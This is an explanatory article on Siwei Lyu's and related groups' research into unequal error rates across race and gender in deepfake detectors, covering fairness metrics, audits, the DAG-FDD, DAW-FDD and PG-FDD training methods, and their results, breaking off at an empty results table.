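# Siwei Lyu's research on fairness and bias in deepfake detectors

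## Unequal error rates in deepfake detectors and how they are measured

A deepfake is an image or video in which deep learning has replaced or altered a person's face so that the result looks genuine. A deepfake detector is a model, now nearly always a neural network, that scores an image or video as real or fake. Detectors sometimes label real images or videos as fake and fake ones as real, and since 2021 several research groups have found that the rates of these errors differ by race, gender and skin tone. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who co-directs its Center for Information Integrity, builds such detectors and has found unequal error rates in his own. *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection* (Ju, Hu and colleagues, 2023), of which he is the senior author, proposes two training losses meant to reduce these differences.

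Most detectors in this research classify one face at a time. Software crops the face from a photograph or video frame, the detector gives it a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold (0.5 in the work of Ju and colleagues) determines whether the face is classified as real or fake.

### Error rates and fairness measures

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real images that the detector labels as fake. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of fake images that it labels as fake. Both depend on the threshold. The AUC, which is independent of the threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher fake score than a randomly chosen real image, so an AUC of 50% is equivalent to guessing.

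A detector can have high overall accuracy and still misclassify many real faces. Ju and colleagues trained Xception, an image network that is a standard baseline for deepfake detection, on FaceForensics++ (FF++), a 2019 dataset of 1,000 real videos and 4,000 manipulated ones. Its accuracy was 91.49%, its AUC 92.76% and its TPR 94.43%, but its FPR was 22.06%, meaning that it classified more than one in five real faces as fake. These errors had little effect on accuracy because about four fifths of the test images were fakes. On social media, real images outnumber fakes, which is why Ju and colleagues prioritize false positives when they compare groups.

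They use three fairness measures, and for all of them lower is better. The FPR gap (G_FPR) is the largest difference in false positive rate between any two groups. The summed FPR deviation (F_FPR) takes each group's distance from the overall false positive rate and adds these distances up:

F_FPR = Σ |FPR of group g − overall FPR|, summed over all groups g

Suppose two groups have equally many real images, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of one group's and 15% of the other's. The gap between the groups is 10 points. The overall rate is 10%, so each group deviates from it by 5 points, and the deviations also sum to 10 points. With two groups of any size, the two measures always agree because the overall rate lies between the group rates. With three or more groups, they can differ.

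The third measure, F_EO, also uses the true positive rate (TPR). It measures departure from equalized odds, a criterion from the wider literature on fair classifiers that a model meets when FPR and TPR are each the same in every group. F_EO adds up every group's distances from the overall FPR and the overall TPR. A variant, F_MEO, keeps only the largest gap between groups. The simple gap measures are still used. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, report the largest differences in FPR and TPR between groups.

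F_EO can exceed 100 because it is a sum of percentage-point distances. Ju and colleagues divide people by gender (male, female) and race (Asian, Black, white, other), which makes eight intersectional groups, one for each combination. Each group has two rates, so F_EO adds up sixteen distances. For Xception on the DFDC, a dataset built for a public detection contest, the total is 119.71, or about 7.5 points per distance on average. F_EO scores are therefore not comparable between a two-group and an eight-group analysis, or between datasets that contain different groups.

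The sums are also sensitive to small groups, because every group counts equally however few images it has. In that DFDC result, Asian men account for about 46 of the 119.71 points. The detector caught 44.44% of the fakes of Asian men, compared with 76.32% of fakes overall. The published rates for this group are consistent with a test set of only 229 real images and 45 fakes, so classifying a few images differently would have changed the total noticeably.

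### The audits of 2021 and 2022

*An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (Trinh and Liu, 2021) was the first audit of deepfake detectors across race and gender. It examined three detectors: MesoInception-4, a small network with few layers; Xception; and Face X-ray, which looks for the seam where one face meets another. All three were trained on FF++. Face X-ray and second copies of MesoInception-4 and Xception were also trained on "blended images", which are fakes that combine two similar faces. Trinh and Liu tested the detectors on real photographs from two face collections with race and gender labels, and on fakes they made by blending faces of the same race and gender.

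Their best-known result is a difference in error rate of up to 10.7 percentage points between subgroups defined by both race and gender. It has often been misreported as a difference between races, for instance by Dinki (2024) in *New deepfake detector designed to be less biased*, a University at Buffalo news article. The largest difference between races alone was 7.6 points. The 10.7-point difference came from the detector Xception without blended images, which, perhaps unexpectedly, had its highest error rate for white women (31.3%) and its lowest for African women (20.6%).

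Yet the same detector wrongly flagged 40.3% of the real images of African women and 27.2% of those of white women. The two results are compatible because the proportion of fakes differed between the groups. The published rates imply that fakes made up about 92% of the test images of African women and about 72% of those of white women, so false positives had little effect on the African women's error rate. If real and fake images had been equally common, both groups would have had an error rate of about 30%. The much-quoted 10.7-point gap in error rate is therefore largely due to the different proportions of fakes, which do not affect the 13-point gap in false positive rate.

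Xception trained on blended images had nearly equal overall error rates for men and women (9.8% and 9.9%), but its FPR was 7.7% for men and 14.0% for women. In all three detectors trained on blended images, Asian women had the highest FPR and African men the lowest TPR. Xception classified 22.4% of real faces of Asian women as fake, compared with 6.8% of those of white men.

*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) focused mainly on skin tone. The group, mostly at Facebook AI, recorded 3,011 paid participants, who stated their own age and gender. Eight raters assigned each person to one of six skin types on the dermatological Fitzpatrick scale. Part of the DFDC's hidden test set came from these recordings, so the group could check the contest's five winning detectors on 4,945 videos with known labels. People with the two darkest skin types made up about a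 third of those recorded, but appeared in between 42% and 50% of the real videos that each detector wrongly called fake. (The paper calls these errors "false negatives"; here they are called false positives.) These figures are shares of errors, not error rates, and the counts are modest, from 141 to 307 videos per detector. However, all five detectors show the same pattern, and half of the 38 real videos that all five got wrong showed people with the two darkest skin types.

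Early audits disagree on gender. Pu, Kuan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Evaluation in Deepfake Detection Models using Metamorphic Testing*, studied MesoInception-4 on an earlier version of the FaceForensics data and found it about four points more accurate on women. Balancing the data by gender barely changed the gap, which was 4.09 points with unbalanced data and 4.00 with balanced data. They then added digital makeup to the test faces, reasoning that makeup should not change whether a face counts as fake. Heavy makeup widened the gap to almost 14 points. Light lipstick alone cut the detection rate for fakes of men from about 90% to about 10%, and for fakes of women from about 92% to 33%. One small detector is a narrow basis for conclusions about detectors in general, but the experiment suggests that equal numbers in the training set do not guarantee equal accuracy.

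Nadimpalli and Rattani (2022), in *GBDF*, found mostly the reverse. They trained and tested five detectors on FF++, and four did worse on women, although women are the majority in that dataset. The exception was LipForensics, which examines only mouth movements. EfficientNet V2-L had an FPR of 11.9% for women and 5.8% for men.

Nadimpalli and Rattani were also the first in this series to try a remedy. They assembled GBDF, a dataset of 10,000 videos from three existing collections, split evenly between men and women, and retrained the five detectors on it. They compared the sexes by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector wrongly flags real videos as often as it misses fakes. The gap between men and women shrank for all five detectors on GBDF's test videos, in the best case from 3.1 percentage points to 1.2. On FF++ it shrank for two and grew for three.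 On DFDC, which is not part of GBDF, it shrank for four, by at most one point, and grew slightly for one.

Even these gains are hard to credit to gender balance alone, because GBDF differs from FF++ in two other ways that could have affected the results. It contains more kinds of forgery, and it leaves out videos that put a man's face on a woman or a woman's on a man, which make up 35% of the FF++ fakes by the pair's count.

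The broadest of the early audits was *Analyzing Fairness in Deepfake Detection With Massively Annotated Databases* (2022), by Xu, Terhörst and colleagues. They added more than 65 million labels to five popular deepfake datasets, covering 47 attributes that go well beyond race and gender to include hair, skin and accessories. They tested three detectors, which *Towards Exploring Fairness in Visual Transformer based Natural and GAN Image Detection* (2023) lists as EfficientNetB0, Xception and Capsule-Forensics-v2. The project's poster, *A Comprehensive Analysis of AI Biases in Deepfake Detection*, reports that the datasets lack diversity and that the detectors are significantly biased toward various attributes. The labels mattered to Lyu's group at least as much as the findings, because the original datasets do not record race or gender, and Ju and colleagues relied on these annotations for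 their own training and testing.

### Unequal training data

Lyu also saw the problem in his own results. Dinki reports that Lyu made a collage from hundreds of real faces that his detectors had wrongly classified as fake, and that the composite had a predominantly darker skin tone. This does not establish that the false positive rate was higher for people with darker skin, because the article does not give the number of real faces of each skin tone that the detectors examined. If most people in the test set had dark skin, the collage would be dark even if the detectors had equal error rates across skin tones. The collage is consistent with the findings of Hazirbas and colleagues, for which the make-up of the dataset is at least roughly known.

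Lyu explains unequal error rates by the way detectors are trained. Training assigns every image a loss, a number that is large when the network's score is far from the correct answer, and adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all images. Each group's weight in that average equals its share of the data. Lyu's example is a dataset with 10,000 samples from one group and 100 from another. An adjustment that lowers the loss by 0.01 on each of the 10,000 images reduces the total loss by 100. Even if it raises the loss by 0.9 on each of the other 100 images, that adds only 90, so the average still falls. Minimizing the average loss therefore favors the larger group when an adjustment that helps one group hurts the other.

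FF++ has a similar but less extreme imbalance. Ju and colleagues trained on 56,724 images of white people and 2,579 of Black people, a ratio of 22 to one. The following table shows the training counts alongside the results of the ordinary Xception detector, trained to minimize average loss.

| Group in FF++ | Training images | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56,724 | 20.10% | 94.09% |
| Asian | 10,488 | 32.67% | 94.92% |
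| Other | 6,348 | 19.58% | 96.07% |
| Black | 2,579 | 24.29% | 95.66% |

The number of training images does not fully explain the differences in FPR. Black faces had the fewest training images and a higher FPR than white faces, but Asian faces had a much higher FPR than Black faces despite having four times as many training images. The small "other" group had a slightly lower FPR than the white majority. The exact order is uncertain because the rates for Black faces are consistent with a test set of only 210 real images, many of them presumably frames from the same videos. The FPR was also higher for women (23.95%) than for men (19.86%), although the training set had more images of women (42,590) than of men (33,549).

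The way the fakes were made may partly explain the unequal error rates. Trinh and Liu labeled the people in FF++ by hand and found that 59% of its fake videos put a face onto a person of another race or gender. Of the 66 fakes that used an Asian woman's face, 40 put it on a white woman and only 7% put it on another Asian woman. If a detector's training data shows Asian women's faces mostly in such mismatched fakes, the detector could learn to treat their features as a sign of forgery. That would fit Ju and colleagues' results, where Asian women had the highest FPR of all eight intersectional groups, 36.72%. But Trinh and Liu did not test this link directly, and their Xception, trained on FF++ without blended images, wrongly flagged Asian women less often than African women (28.7% against 40.3%).

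## Two training methods that reduce the gaps

Ju and colleagues change the loss that training minimizes and leave the data and the network as they are. Both of their methods replace the average loss with one that gives weight only to cases the detector handles poorly. DAG-FDD (demographic-agnostic fair deepfake detection) selects these cases without information about race or gender. DAW-FDD (demographic-aware fair deepfake detection) selects them group by group, so it needs race and gender labels during training, but not when the detector is in use.

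### DAG-FDD

DAG-FDD minimizes the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that equals the average loss over the worst-scoring fraction α of cases:

CVaR_α = min over λ of [ λ + (1 / (α n)) × Σ max(0, ℓ_i − λ) ], summed over all n training images

Here ℓ_i is the loss of image i and λ is a cutoff. Only images whose loss exceeds λ add to the sum. The expression is smallest when λ separates the fraction α of images with the highest losses from the rest, and that minimum is the average loss of those images.

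Training alternates between two steps on each batch of 640 images. With the network fixed, a binary search finds the best λ for the batch, which is easy because the expression is convex in λ. With λ fixed, an ordinary gradient step updates the network, except that images with losses below the cutoff contribute nothing. At α = 0.5, each update depends on roughly the 320 images with the highest losses, and each of these counts double. The search raised training time from 2.6 to 3.0 minutes per pass through the data.

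Ju and colleagues justify DAG-FDD theoretically with a proposition from earlier work. If α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, CVaR is at least as high as the average loss of the worst-off group. This is because CVaR is the highest average loss that any fraction α of the data can have. If a group makes up at least that fraction, its average loss is no higher than that of its own worst images, which cannot exceed CVaR. Lowering CVaR therefore lowers an upper bound on every group's average loss, even if the groups are unknown.

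Suppose a dataset has eight majority images with a loss of 0.1 each and two minority images with a loss of 1.5 each. The average loss is 0.38. At α = 0.2, the minority's share of the dataset, CVaR is the average of the two highest losses, 1.5, which equals the minority's average loss. At α = 0.5, CVaR is the average of the five highest losses, three of which come from the majority, so it falls to 0.66. The minority's average loss is more than twice that, so the bound fails.

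The second case resembles the experiments. Ju and colleagues used α = 0.5 on FF++, where Black faces are about 3% of the training images. At that setting the bound holds only for groups that make up at least half of the data, which in FF++ means women (56%) and white people (75%). Even 0.1, the smallest value they tried, would not have covered Black faces. Any gains for small groups under DAG-FDD are therefore empirical and not guaranteed by the proposition.

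### DAW-FDD

DAW-FDD applies CVaR at two levels. Within each group g, it averages the losses of the hardest fraction α_g of images, which gives a group loss L_g. It then applies the CVaR formula to the group losses:

DAW-FDD loss = min over λ of [ λ + (1 / (α × number of groups)) × Σ max(0, L_g − λ) ], summed over all groups g

The groups are the eight intersectional groups. On FF++, *Appendix for "Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection"* (2024) gives α = 0.5 and α_g = 0.9, so training concentrates on the four groups with the highest losses and leaves out the easiest tenth of the images in each. The outer level counts groups instead of images, so the 1,111 training images of Black women can carry as much weight as the 31,281 of white women. In the ten-image example, α = 0.5 with two groups selects only the worse group, and the loss is 1.5, compared with 0.66 for DAG-FDD.

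The inner level deals with a different imbalance, between fake and real images. Most of the images are fakes, so a group's plain average loss mostly reflects how well the detector recognizes fakes. Images with very low losses are likely to be fakes, so leaving them out gives real images more influence.

Two older ideas of fairness are limiting cases of DAW-FDD. When α and α_g are both close to 1, it minimizes the plain average of the group losses, which Ju and colleagues link to the economist John Harsanyi's impartial observer. When α is close to 0 and α_g is close to 1, it minimizes the loss of the worst-off group alone, as in the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle. The chosen settings lie between the two. In practice, a random batch of 640 FF++ images contains only about nine of Black women, so the estimate of their group loss is noisy at each step.

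Lyu's public explanations differ somewhat from these formulas. Dinki quotes his analogy of a teacher with 80 students who do well and 20 who do poorly, in which the remedy is a weighted average that favors "the students around the middle". The formulas instead favor the students who do worst. At α = 0.5 the cutoff lies near the middle, so cases just above it count, but no more than the hardest ones. In Nieman Lab's *Deepfake detection improves when using algorithms that are more aware of demographic diversity* (2024), Lyu and Ju write that the label-free method, DAG-FDD, focuses on features invisible to the human eye, but it sorts images by their loss and has no component that looks for such features.

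### Results on FaceForensics++

In the main experiment, Ju and colleagues trained Xception on FF++ with each loss and tested it on faces of different people from the same dataset. They repeated the training five times with different random seeds. The fairness measures in the table are for the eight intersectional groups. All figures are percentages or percentage points, with the standard deviation across the five runs in parentheses.

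| Measure | Ordinary | DAG-FDD | DAW-FDD | Ordinary, five-run mean | DAG-FDD, five-run mean | DAW-FDD, five-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR gap | 17.93 | 9.65 | 6.61 | 24.00 (9.00) | 13.83 (11.86) | 11.53 (3.43) |
| Summed FPR deviation | 31.59 | 21.21 | 14.06 | 45.50 (16.39) | 24.38 (17.04) | 26.55 (7.97) |
| F_EO | 53.95 | 48.10 | 33.84 | 63.24 (12.96) | 48.52 (15.37) | 47.50 (10.99) |
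| Overall FPR | 22.06 | 9.54 | 11.46 | 19.28 (7.14) | 13.43 (7.00) | 12.21 (4.05) |
| Accuracy | 91.49 | 93.63 | 94.17 | 93.29 (1.60) | 93.81 (1.13) | 94.11 (0.66) |

In the single run, both methods narrowed the gap between groups' false positive rates (the shares of real images misclassified) while lowering the rate for all eight groups. The rate for Asian women fell from 36.72% to 13.29% with DAG-FDD and 14.49% with DAW-FDD.

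However, much of the narrowing under DAG-FDD came from a general fall in false positives. The overall FPR fell by 57% and the gap between groups by 46%, so the gap grew relative to the overall rate. The highest group rate was 2.0 times the lowest with ordinary training, 3.1 times with DAG-FDD and 1.8 times with DAW-FDD. Only DAW-FDD reduced both the gap and this ratio.

Nieman Lab and Dinki both report that accuracy rose from about 91.5% to 94.17%, but those figures come from a single run. Over five runs the average rise was 0.8 points, and accuracy under ordinary training alone varied by 1.6 points. If the runs are independent, the reduction in the FPR gap is nearly three standard errors for DAW-FDD but about one and a half for DAG-FDD, which is weak evidence. The repeated runs also do not clearly support the ranking of the two methods. DAG-FDD has the lower mean on summed FPR deviation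 and DAW-FDD on the other fairness measures, but these differences are all smaller than the spread between runs.

Ju and colleagues also tried balancing the training set. They kept the 1,111 images in the smallest intersectional group and randomly drew the same number from each of the others, which left about 8,900 of the original 76,139. The resulting detector wrongly flagged 50.77% of real faces, its AUC fell to 83.17%, and its FPR gap grew to 28.90 points. They attribute this to the loss of training data, which is plausible, since a detector that has learned little makes many errors, and those errors can differ widely between groups. But they did not report results for an unbalanced sample of the same size, so the experiment is mainly evidence against balancing by discarding images. It provides little evidence about a balanced set as large as the original.

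Existing fairness losses came closer to matching DAG-FDD and DAW-FDD. A label-free method called χ²-DRO, which also emphasizes high-loss images, had a slightly smaller FPR gap than DAG-FDD (8.73 points), but a larger F_EO. Group DRO, which concentrates on the worst-off group, increased the gap to 21.86 points with Xception. With RECCE, a specialized deepfake detector, it cut the gap from 30.26 to 15.17, close to DAW-FDD's 13.54. DAW-FDD's advantage over other losses that use labels therefore depends on the detector.

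Two later papers retested both methods with Xception. *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* (Ding, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern on FF++, where summed FPR deviation was 36.03 with ordinary training, 24.08 with DAG-FDD and 14.36 with DAW-FDD. Hu is a co-author of both papers, and the AUC for DAW-FDD is identical to two decimals, so this may not be an independent replication. Ding and colleagues also found that the largest group difference in the share of images labeled fake rose from 14.64 points to about 26 with either method. That measure, called demographic parity, does not depend on which images are actually fake, so it is a weaker sign of unfairness than a difference in error rates.

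Brown and Russell independently retested both methods on another dataset, OpenForensics, with 14 groups that a classifier assigned by apparent gender and ethnicity. The FPR gap fell from 5.3 points to 2.1 with either method. Accuracy rose from 94.9% to 97.1% with DAG-FDD and 96.8% with DAW-FDD, and no group's accuracy fell. Using demographic labels brought no visible benefit in this test, which is an advantage for DAG-FDD because it doesn't need them and most datasets lack them.

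### Small test groups

Some of the FF++ results depend on very few people. The Xception false positive rates for Black men under the three losses are 21.74%, 9.78% and 15.22%, or 20, 9 and 14 errors in 92 images. The twelve rates published for this group with four other detectors are also whole multiples of 1/92. The ordinary detector's published accuracy for Black men also matches a test set of 92 real and 510 fake images, so the figure of 92 is fairly secure.

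If the 92 images were independent, the rate of 21.74% would have a standard error of 4.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 30%. The rate of 15.22% under DAW-FDD would have a standard error of 3.7 points. Frames from the same video resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger.

This matters for the main result because Black men had the highest rate under DAW-FDD. The 6.61-point gap is the difference between the rates for Black men (14 errors in 92 images) and women in the "other" category (13 in 151). Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that such measures are biased upward. The gap between the highest and lowest rates compares whichever groups are furthest apart by chance, and a sum of absolute deviations counts random variation in either direction as disparity. This upward bias is greatest when some groups are small.

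The group sizes implied by the published rates allow a rough estimate of this effect. If a detector had the same true FPR of 11.46% in all eight groups, chance alone would produce an expected gap of about 6.5 points on this test set. DAW-FDD's gap of 6.61 points is close to that, although real differences of several points could still exist. The larger five-run mean of 11.53 points suggests that some do. For the ordinary detector, chance would account for about 8.5 of the 17.93 points, so small groups alone are unlikely to explain its inequality. The improvement for Asian women is also better supported, with errors on their 414 real images falling from 152 to 60 under DAW-FDD.

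### Accuracy and missed fakes

Outside the main experiment, improving fairness more often made detection worse. Ju and colleagues trained and tested Xception on three more datasets: Celeb-DF, made from videos of celebrities; DFD, released by Google and its sister company Jigsaw; and the DFDC. They also trained four other detectors on FF++. The FPR gap in the table is again intersectional.

| Detector and dataset | FPR gap, ordinary | FPR gap, DAG-FDD | FPR gap, DAW-FDD | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, DAG-FDD | Accuracy, DAW-FDD |
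|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception, Celeb-DF | 11.81 | 2.54 | 3.80 | 94.05 | 89.44 | 87.21 |
| Xception, DFD | 8.67 | 8.30 | 7.20 | 89.09 | 88.28 | 88.14 |
| Xception, DFDC | 20.17 | 14.65 | 11.19 | 86.87 | 86.61 | 88.37 |
| ResNet-50, FF++ | 20.06 | 16.68 | 13.28 | 92.37 | 92.15 | 90.58 |
| EfficientNet-B3, FF++ | 13.38 | 10.87 | 6.43 | 94.09 | 92.65 | 91.49 |
| DSP-FWA, FF++ | 21.38 | 15.61 | 12.84 | 88.74 | 89.05 | 87.97 |
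| RECCE, FF++ | 30.26 | 15.40 | 13.54 | 94.74 | 95.23 | 94.10 |

The FPR gap shrank in every case, which is the strongest evidence that the methods work as intended. Accuracy fell in six of the seven cases with DAW-FDD and in five with DAG-FDD.

Accuracy fell most on Celeb-DF. With DAW-FDD, the overall FPR fell from 13.01% to 2.10%, but the share of fakes detected also fell, from 95.83% to 84.53%. The AUC rose slightly, so the detector still ranked fakes above real images at least as well as before, but it labelled fewer images as fake at the threshold of 0.5. This lowered accuracy because fakes make up about four fifths of the test set. If real and fake images were equally common, ordinary training and DAW-FDD would be almost equally accurate, at about 91%. On a platform where most images are real, DAW-FDD would be more accurate.

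That trade is harder to defend for Black people because the detector already missed fakes of them most often. It caught 79.62% of these fakes with ordinary training and 70.22% with DAW-FDD. The AUC for Black people hardly changed (91.47% to 91.52%), so DAW-FDD produced fewer false positives and more missed fakes for them, with almost no improvement in the detector's ability to tell real from fake. The published detection rates for Black people and for men are identical under all three losses, which implies that every fake of a man in the test set shows a Black man, so the effects of race and gender can't be separated in this result.

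The racial F_EO on Celeb-DF rose from 26.06 to 33.91 because detection stayed at 100% for the "other" group while the overall rate fell. The rise does not reflect growing discrimination against Black people. Detection fell more for white people, from 96.74% to 85.31%, than for Black people, and the difference between the two groups narrowed by two points.

The results on DFD show more clearly that a gap can narrow while errors increase for both groups. DAW-FDD cut the racial FPR gap from 7.35 to 2.36 points, but the FPR rose from 19.48% to 25.97% for Black people and from 26.83% to 28.34% for white people. The gap narrowed because the rate rose more for Black people, who had the lower rate to begin with. Brown and Russell call this "levelling down" and guard against it by counting how many groups keep at least their original accuracy.

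The way Ju and colleagues chose α and α_g contributed to these losses. Among the settings they tried, they took the one with the lowest intersectional summed FPR deviation on validation data, as long as AUC fell by no more than 5%. This criterion doesn't count missed fakes, so a detector can do well on it by labeling fewer images as fake. When they chose the settings for Celeb-DF by F_EO instead, DAW-FDD detected 91.99% of fakes and had 93.04% accuracy, one point below ordinary training instead of seven. The FPR gap on the test set was also smaller, at 2.96 points.

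Lyu told Dinki that there can be a small trade-off, but that "we can guarantee that the performance degradation is limited". The tuning rule does limit the drop in AUC, which never fell by as much as one point in these experiments. But the rule doesn't limit the loss of accuracy or the number of missed fakes. On Celeb-DF, accuracy fell by almost seven points even though the AUC rose.

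## Keeping detectors fair on unseen kinds of deepfake

Detectors are used on people, cameras and forgery methods that were not in their training data. They tend to lose accuracy in these conditions, according to the overview of earlier work in *FairReL* (2026). Gains in fairness may disappear too. Researchers check for this with cross-domain testing, training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another.

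In an appendix, Ju and colleagues report one such test, in which they trained Xception on FF++ and tested it on the DFDC. Both DAG-FDD and DAW-FDD made false positives less even across groups than ordinary training did. The summed FPR deviation rose from 30.70 points to 49.27 with DAG-FDD and 45.34 with DAW-FDD, and the FPR gap rose from 17.19 points to 24.16 and 21.50. F_EO, which also counts differences in the detection of fakes, fell slightly, from 122.51 to 117.19 and 119.32.

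All three detectors performed poorly. With ordinary training, Xception labeled 71.60% of the fakes as fake, but it also labeled 59.54% of the real images as fake. Its AUC was 58.81%, compared with 92.40% for an Xception trained on the DFDC itself.

The false positive rate (FPR) depends only on real images, so unfamiliar forgeries in the test set cannot affect it. Any change in a detector's FPR between FF++ and the DFDC comes from differences in the real videos, such as the people, lighting and cameras. Cross-domain tests therefore measure the effects of both unfamiliar footage and unfamiliar forgeries.

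### Conflicting results for the ordinary detector

*Preserving Fairness Generalization in Deepfake Detection* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first method designed to keep detectors fair across datasets. Hu, a former student of Lyu's, led the work at Purdue University. Ju is a co-author, but Lyu is not. The group also trained Xception on FF++ and tested it on the DFDC. Its result for DAW-FDD almost matches the earlier one, but its result for ordinary training differs.

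| FF++ to DFDC | Ordinary | DAW-FDD |
|---|---|---|
| Summed FPR deviation, Ju and colleagues | 30.70 | 45.34 |
| Summed FPR deviation, Lin and colleagues | 52.77 | 45.14 |
| AUC, Ju and colleagues | 58.81 | 59.95 |
| AUC, Lin and colleagues | 56.72 | 59.96 |

DAW-FDD makes the deviation worse in the 2023 paper and better in the 2024 paper. The training setups differ, with Ju and colleagues using batches of 640 images and 200 passes through the data, and Lin and colleagues using batches of 16 and 100 passes. But chance alone may explain the conflict. Ju and colleagues' five runs of ordinary training varied so much on FF++ (a standard deviation of 16.39 points) that a 22-point difference between two runs is not unusual.

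The DAW-FDD figures may agree because they come from the same trained network. The two papers also give identical figures for DAW-FDD on FF++ (a deviation of 14.06 and an AUC of 97.46%). Neither paper confirms that the network is the same, and neither repeats the ordinary detector's DFDC test, so it is unclear which baseline is typical. DAW-FDD's deviation is about three times as large on the DFDC as on FF++, and both datasets contain the same eight groups.

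Lin and colleagues argue that DAW-FDD does not stay fair across datasets, and they illustrate this with DFD, but the differences there are small. The largest equalized-odds gap (F_MEO) was 29.37 points with DAW-FDD and 28.52 with ordinary training, and the demographic parity gap was 15.75 compared with 15.31. Across their four fairness measures and three unseen datasets, DAW-FDD with Xception was fairer than ordinary training in nine of twelve comparisons. These results show that its advantage is unreliable on new data, but not that it generally disappears.

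### Entangled features and sharp minima

Lin and colleagues propose two reasons why fairness carries over poorly. One is that the features that reveal a forgery are entangled with those that reveal race and gender. They cite a theorem from Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*. Let X be an image, Y its true label (real or fake), Ŷ the predicted label and D the person's group. If X is entangled with both Y and D, then a perfect classifier, meaning one for which P(Ŷ | X) = P(Y | X), does not necessarily satisfy demographic parity:

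P(Ŷ = fake | D = group A) = P(Ŷ = fake | D = group B)

The proof is a single counterexample, which translates easily to deepfakes. Suppose two groups have equally many images, and half of each group's images are fake. Forgery leaves a visible trace on faces in group A but not in group B, and the classifier's only input is whether an image has a trace. Every image with a trace is fake, and the classifier labels it as such. One third of the images without a trace are fake, so the classifier labels each image without a trace as fake with a probability of one third. It therefore labels two thirds of group A's images as fake but only one third of group B's.

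A "perfect" classifier here is as good as the image allows, but it can still make errors. The theorem shows that such a classifier can treat groups differently, but not that deepfake detectors do so for this reason. Locatello and colleagues call the example a worst case and advise caution in interpreting it. Separating the features would not help in this example, because fakes of group B contain no evidence of forgery. The false positive rate is one third in both groups, so the example has no FPR gap. The theorem also does not involve a change of dataset, so it cannot explain why a detector that is fair on FF++ becomes unfair on other datasets.

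Locatello and colleagues found more support for the idea in 12,600 models trained on seven datasets of simple images, such as geometric shapes, toys and cars. Models that better separated the underlying factors generally led to fairer predictions. This is a correlation, and none of the datasets consisted of faces.

The other proposed reason is that training settles in sharp minima, where the loss is low but rises steeply if the network's weights change slightly. At a flat minimum, the same change barely raises the loss. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) traces the idea that flat minima work better on new data back to at least 1997. Lin and colleagues plotted DAW-FDD's loss as the weights varied and found many peaks and valleys.

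Research is divided on whether flatter minima help a model perform better on new data. The same 2024 overview cites methods that found flatter minima and performed better on new domains. But *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) reports that sharpness predicts performance on new data poorly, and that in several cases sharper minima had lower error on unfamiliar data. That study mostly examined transformers, a different type of network from Xception, so it does not rule out the explanation here. Still, its results make a plot of a sharp loss surface weak evidence by itself.

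### How PG-FDD works

Later papers call Lin and colleagues' method PG-FDD. It needs three labels for each training image: whether it is real or fake, the person's race and gender, and which forgery method produced it, if any. The FF++ fakes in their experiments come from five methods.

PG-FDD takes images in pairs, one real and one fake. Three encoders with the same design but separate weights extract content features (mainly the background), forgery features and demographic features. The forgery features have two parts, one specific to a single forgery method and one common to all methods. Detection relies on the common part, which is more likely to help with unseen deepfakes.

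Several losses push each kind of information into the right features. One classifier has to tell real from fake using the common forgery features, and another has to name the forgery method using the specific ones. A third has to identify the person's group from the demographic features, with a margin that is larger for small groups:

margin of group g = δ / n_g^(1/4)

Here n_g is the number of training images of the group and δ is 2.89. Training subtracts the margin from the score of the correct group, so the network must score that group clearly above the others. On FF++ the margin is 0.50 for Black women (1,111 images) and 0.22 for white women (31,281 images). The larger margin helps the network learn to recognize small groups, but does not by itself give them more weight in detecting fakes.

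A contrastive loss then arranges the forgery features by similarity:

contrastive loss = max(0, b + distance to a matching image − distance to a non-matching image)

The loss is zero when the non-matching image is at least b farther away than the matching one, with b set to 3. For the specific features, images match if they come from the same forgery method. For the common features, they match if both are real or both are fake, which draws together fakes made in different ways.

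A reconstruction loss checks that the features together still describe the whole image. A decoder rebuilds each image twice, once from its own features and once with the forgery features of the other image in the pair. Both versions should match the original pixel by pixel. Because swapping the forgery features should not change the picture, the content and demographic features have to contain everything visible in it.

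PG-FDD then leaves out the content features and combines the common forgery features f with the demographic features d:

combined features = σ(d) × (f − μ(f)) / σ(f) + μ(d)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation within each channel of the network. The formula, which comes from image style transfer, standardizes the forgery features and then gives them the mean and standard deviation of the demographic features. A final classifier uses the result to label the image real or fake. It trains with the same kind of two-level loss as DAW-FDD. In use, the detector derives the demographic features from the image, so nobody has to supply the person's race or gender.

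According to Locatello and colleagues, separating out sensitive features helps because the classifier can then ignore them, although this may reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues consider that loss too great for deepfakes, so they put the demographic features back after separating them. Forgery methods alter the face, where a network also finds signs of race and gender, so discarding those signs could discard evidence of forgery.

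The last component is sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for flat minima. Each update has two steps, where θ stands for the network's weights, L for the total loss, γ for the size of the disturbance (0.05) and β for the learning rate:

ε = γ × sign(gradient of L at θ)

new θ = θ − β × (gradient of L at θ + ε)

The first step finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss as much as possible. The second computes the gradient at the changed weights and uses it to update the original weights. Training therefore favors weights where the loss stays low after small changes.

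The small batches may be a weakness. Only about one in five random batches of 16 FF++ images includes a Black woman, so in most updates this group cannot affect the fairness loss.

### Results on unseen datasets

Lin and colleagues trained and tuned the detectors on FF++ without using the other three datasets. They compared PG-FDD with DAW-FDD, ordinary training and UCF, a 2023 detector that also isolates common forgery features but ignores demographic ones. The table shows their results with Xception.

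| Test set | Deviation, ordinary | Deviation, DAW-FDD | Deviation, UCF | Deviation, PG-FDD | AUC, ordinary | AUC, DAW-FDD | AUC, UCF | AUC, PG-FDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
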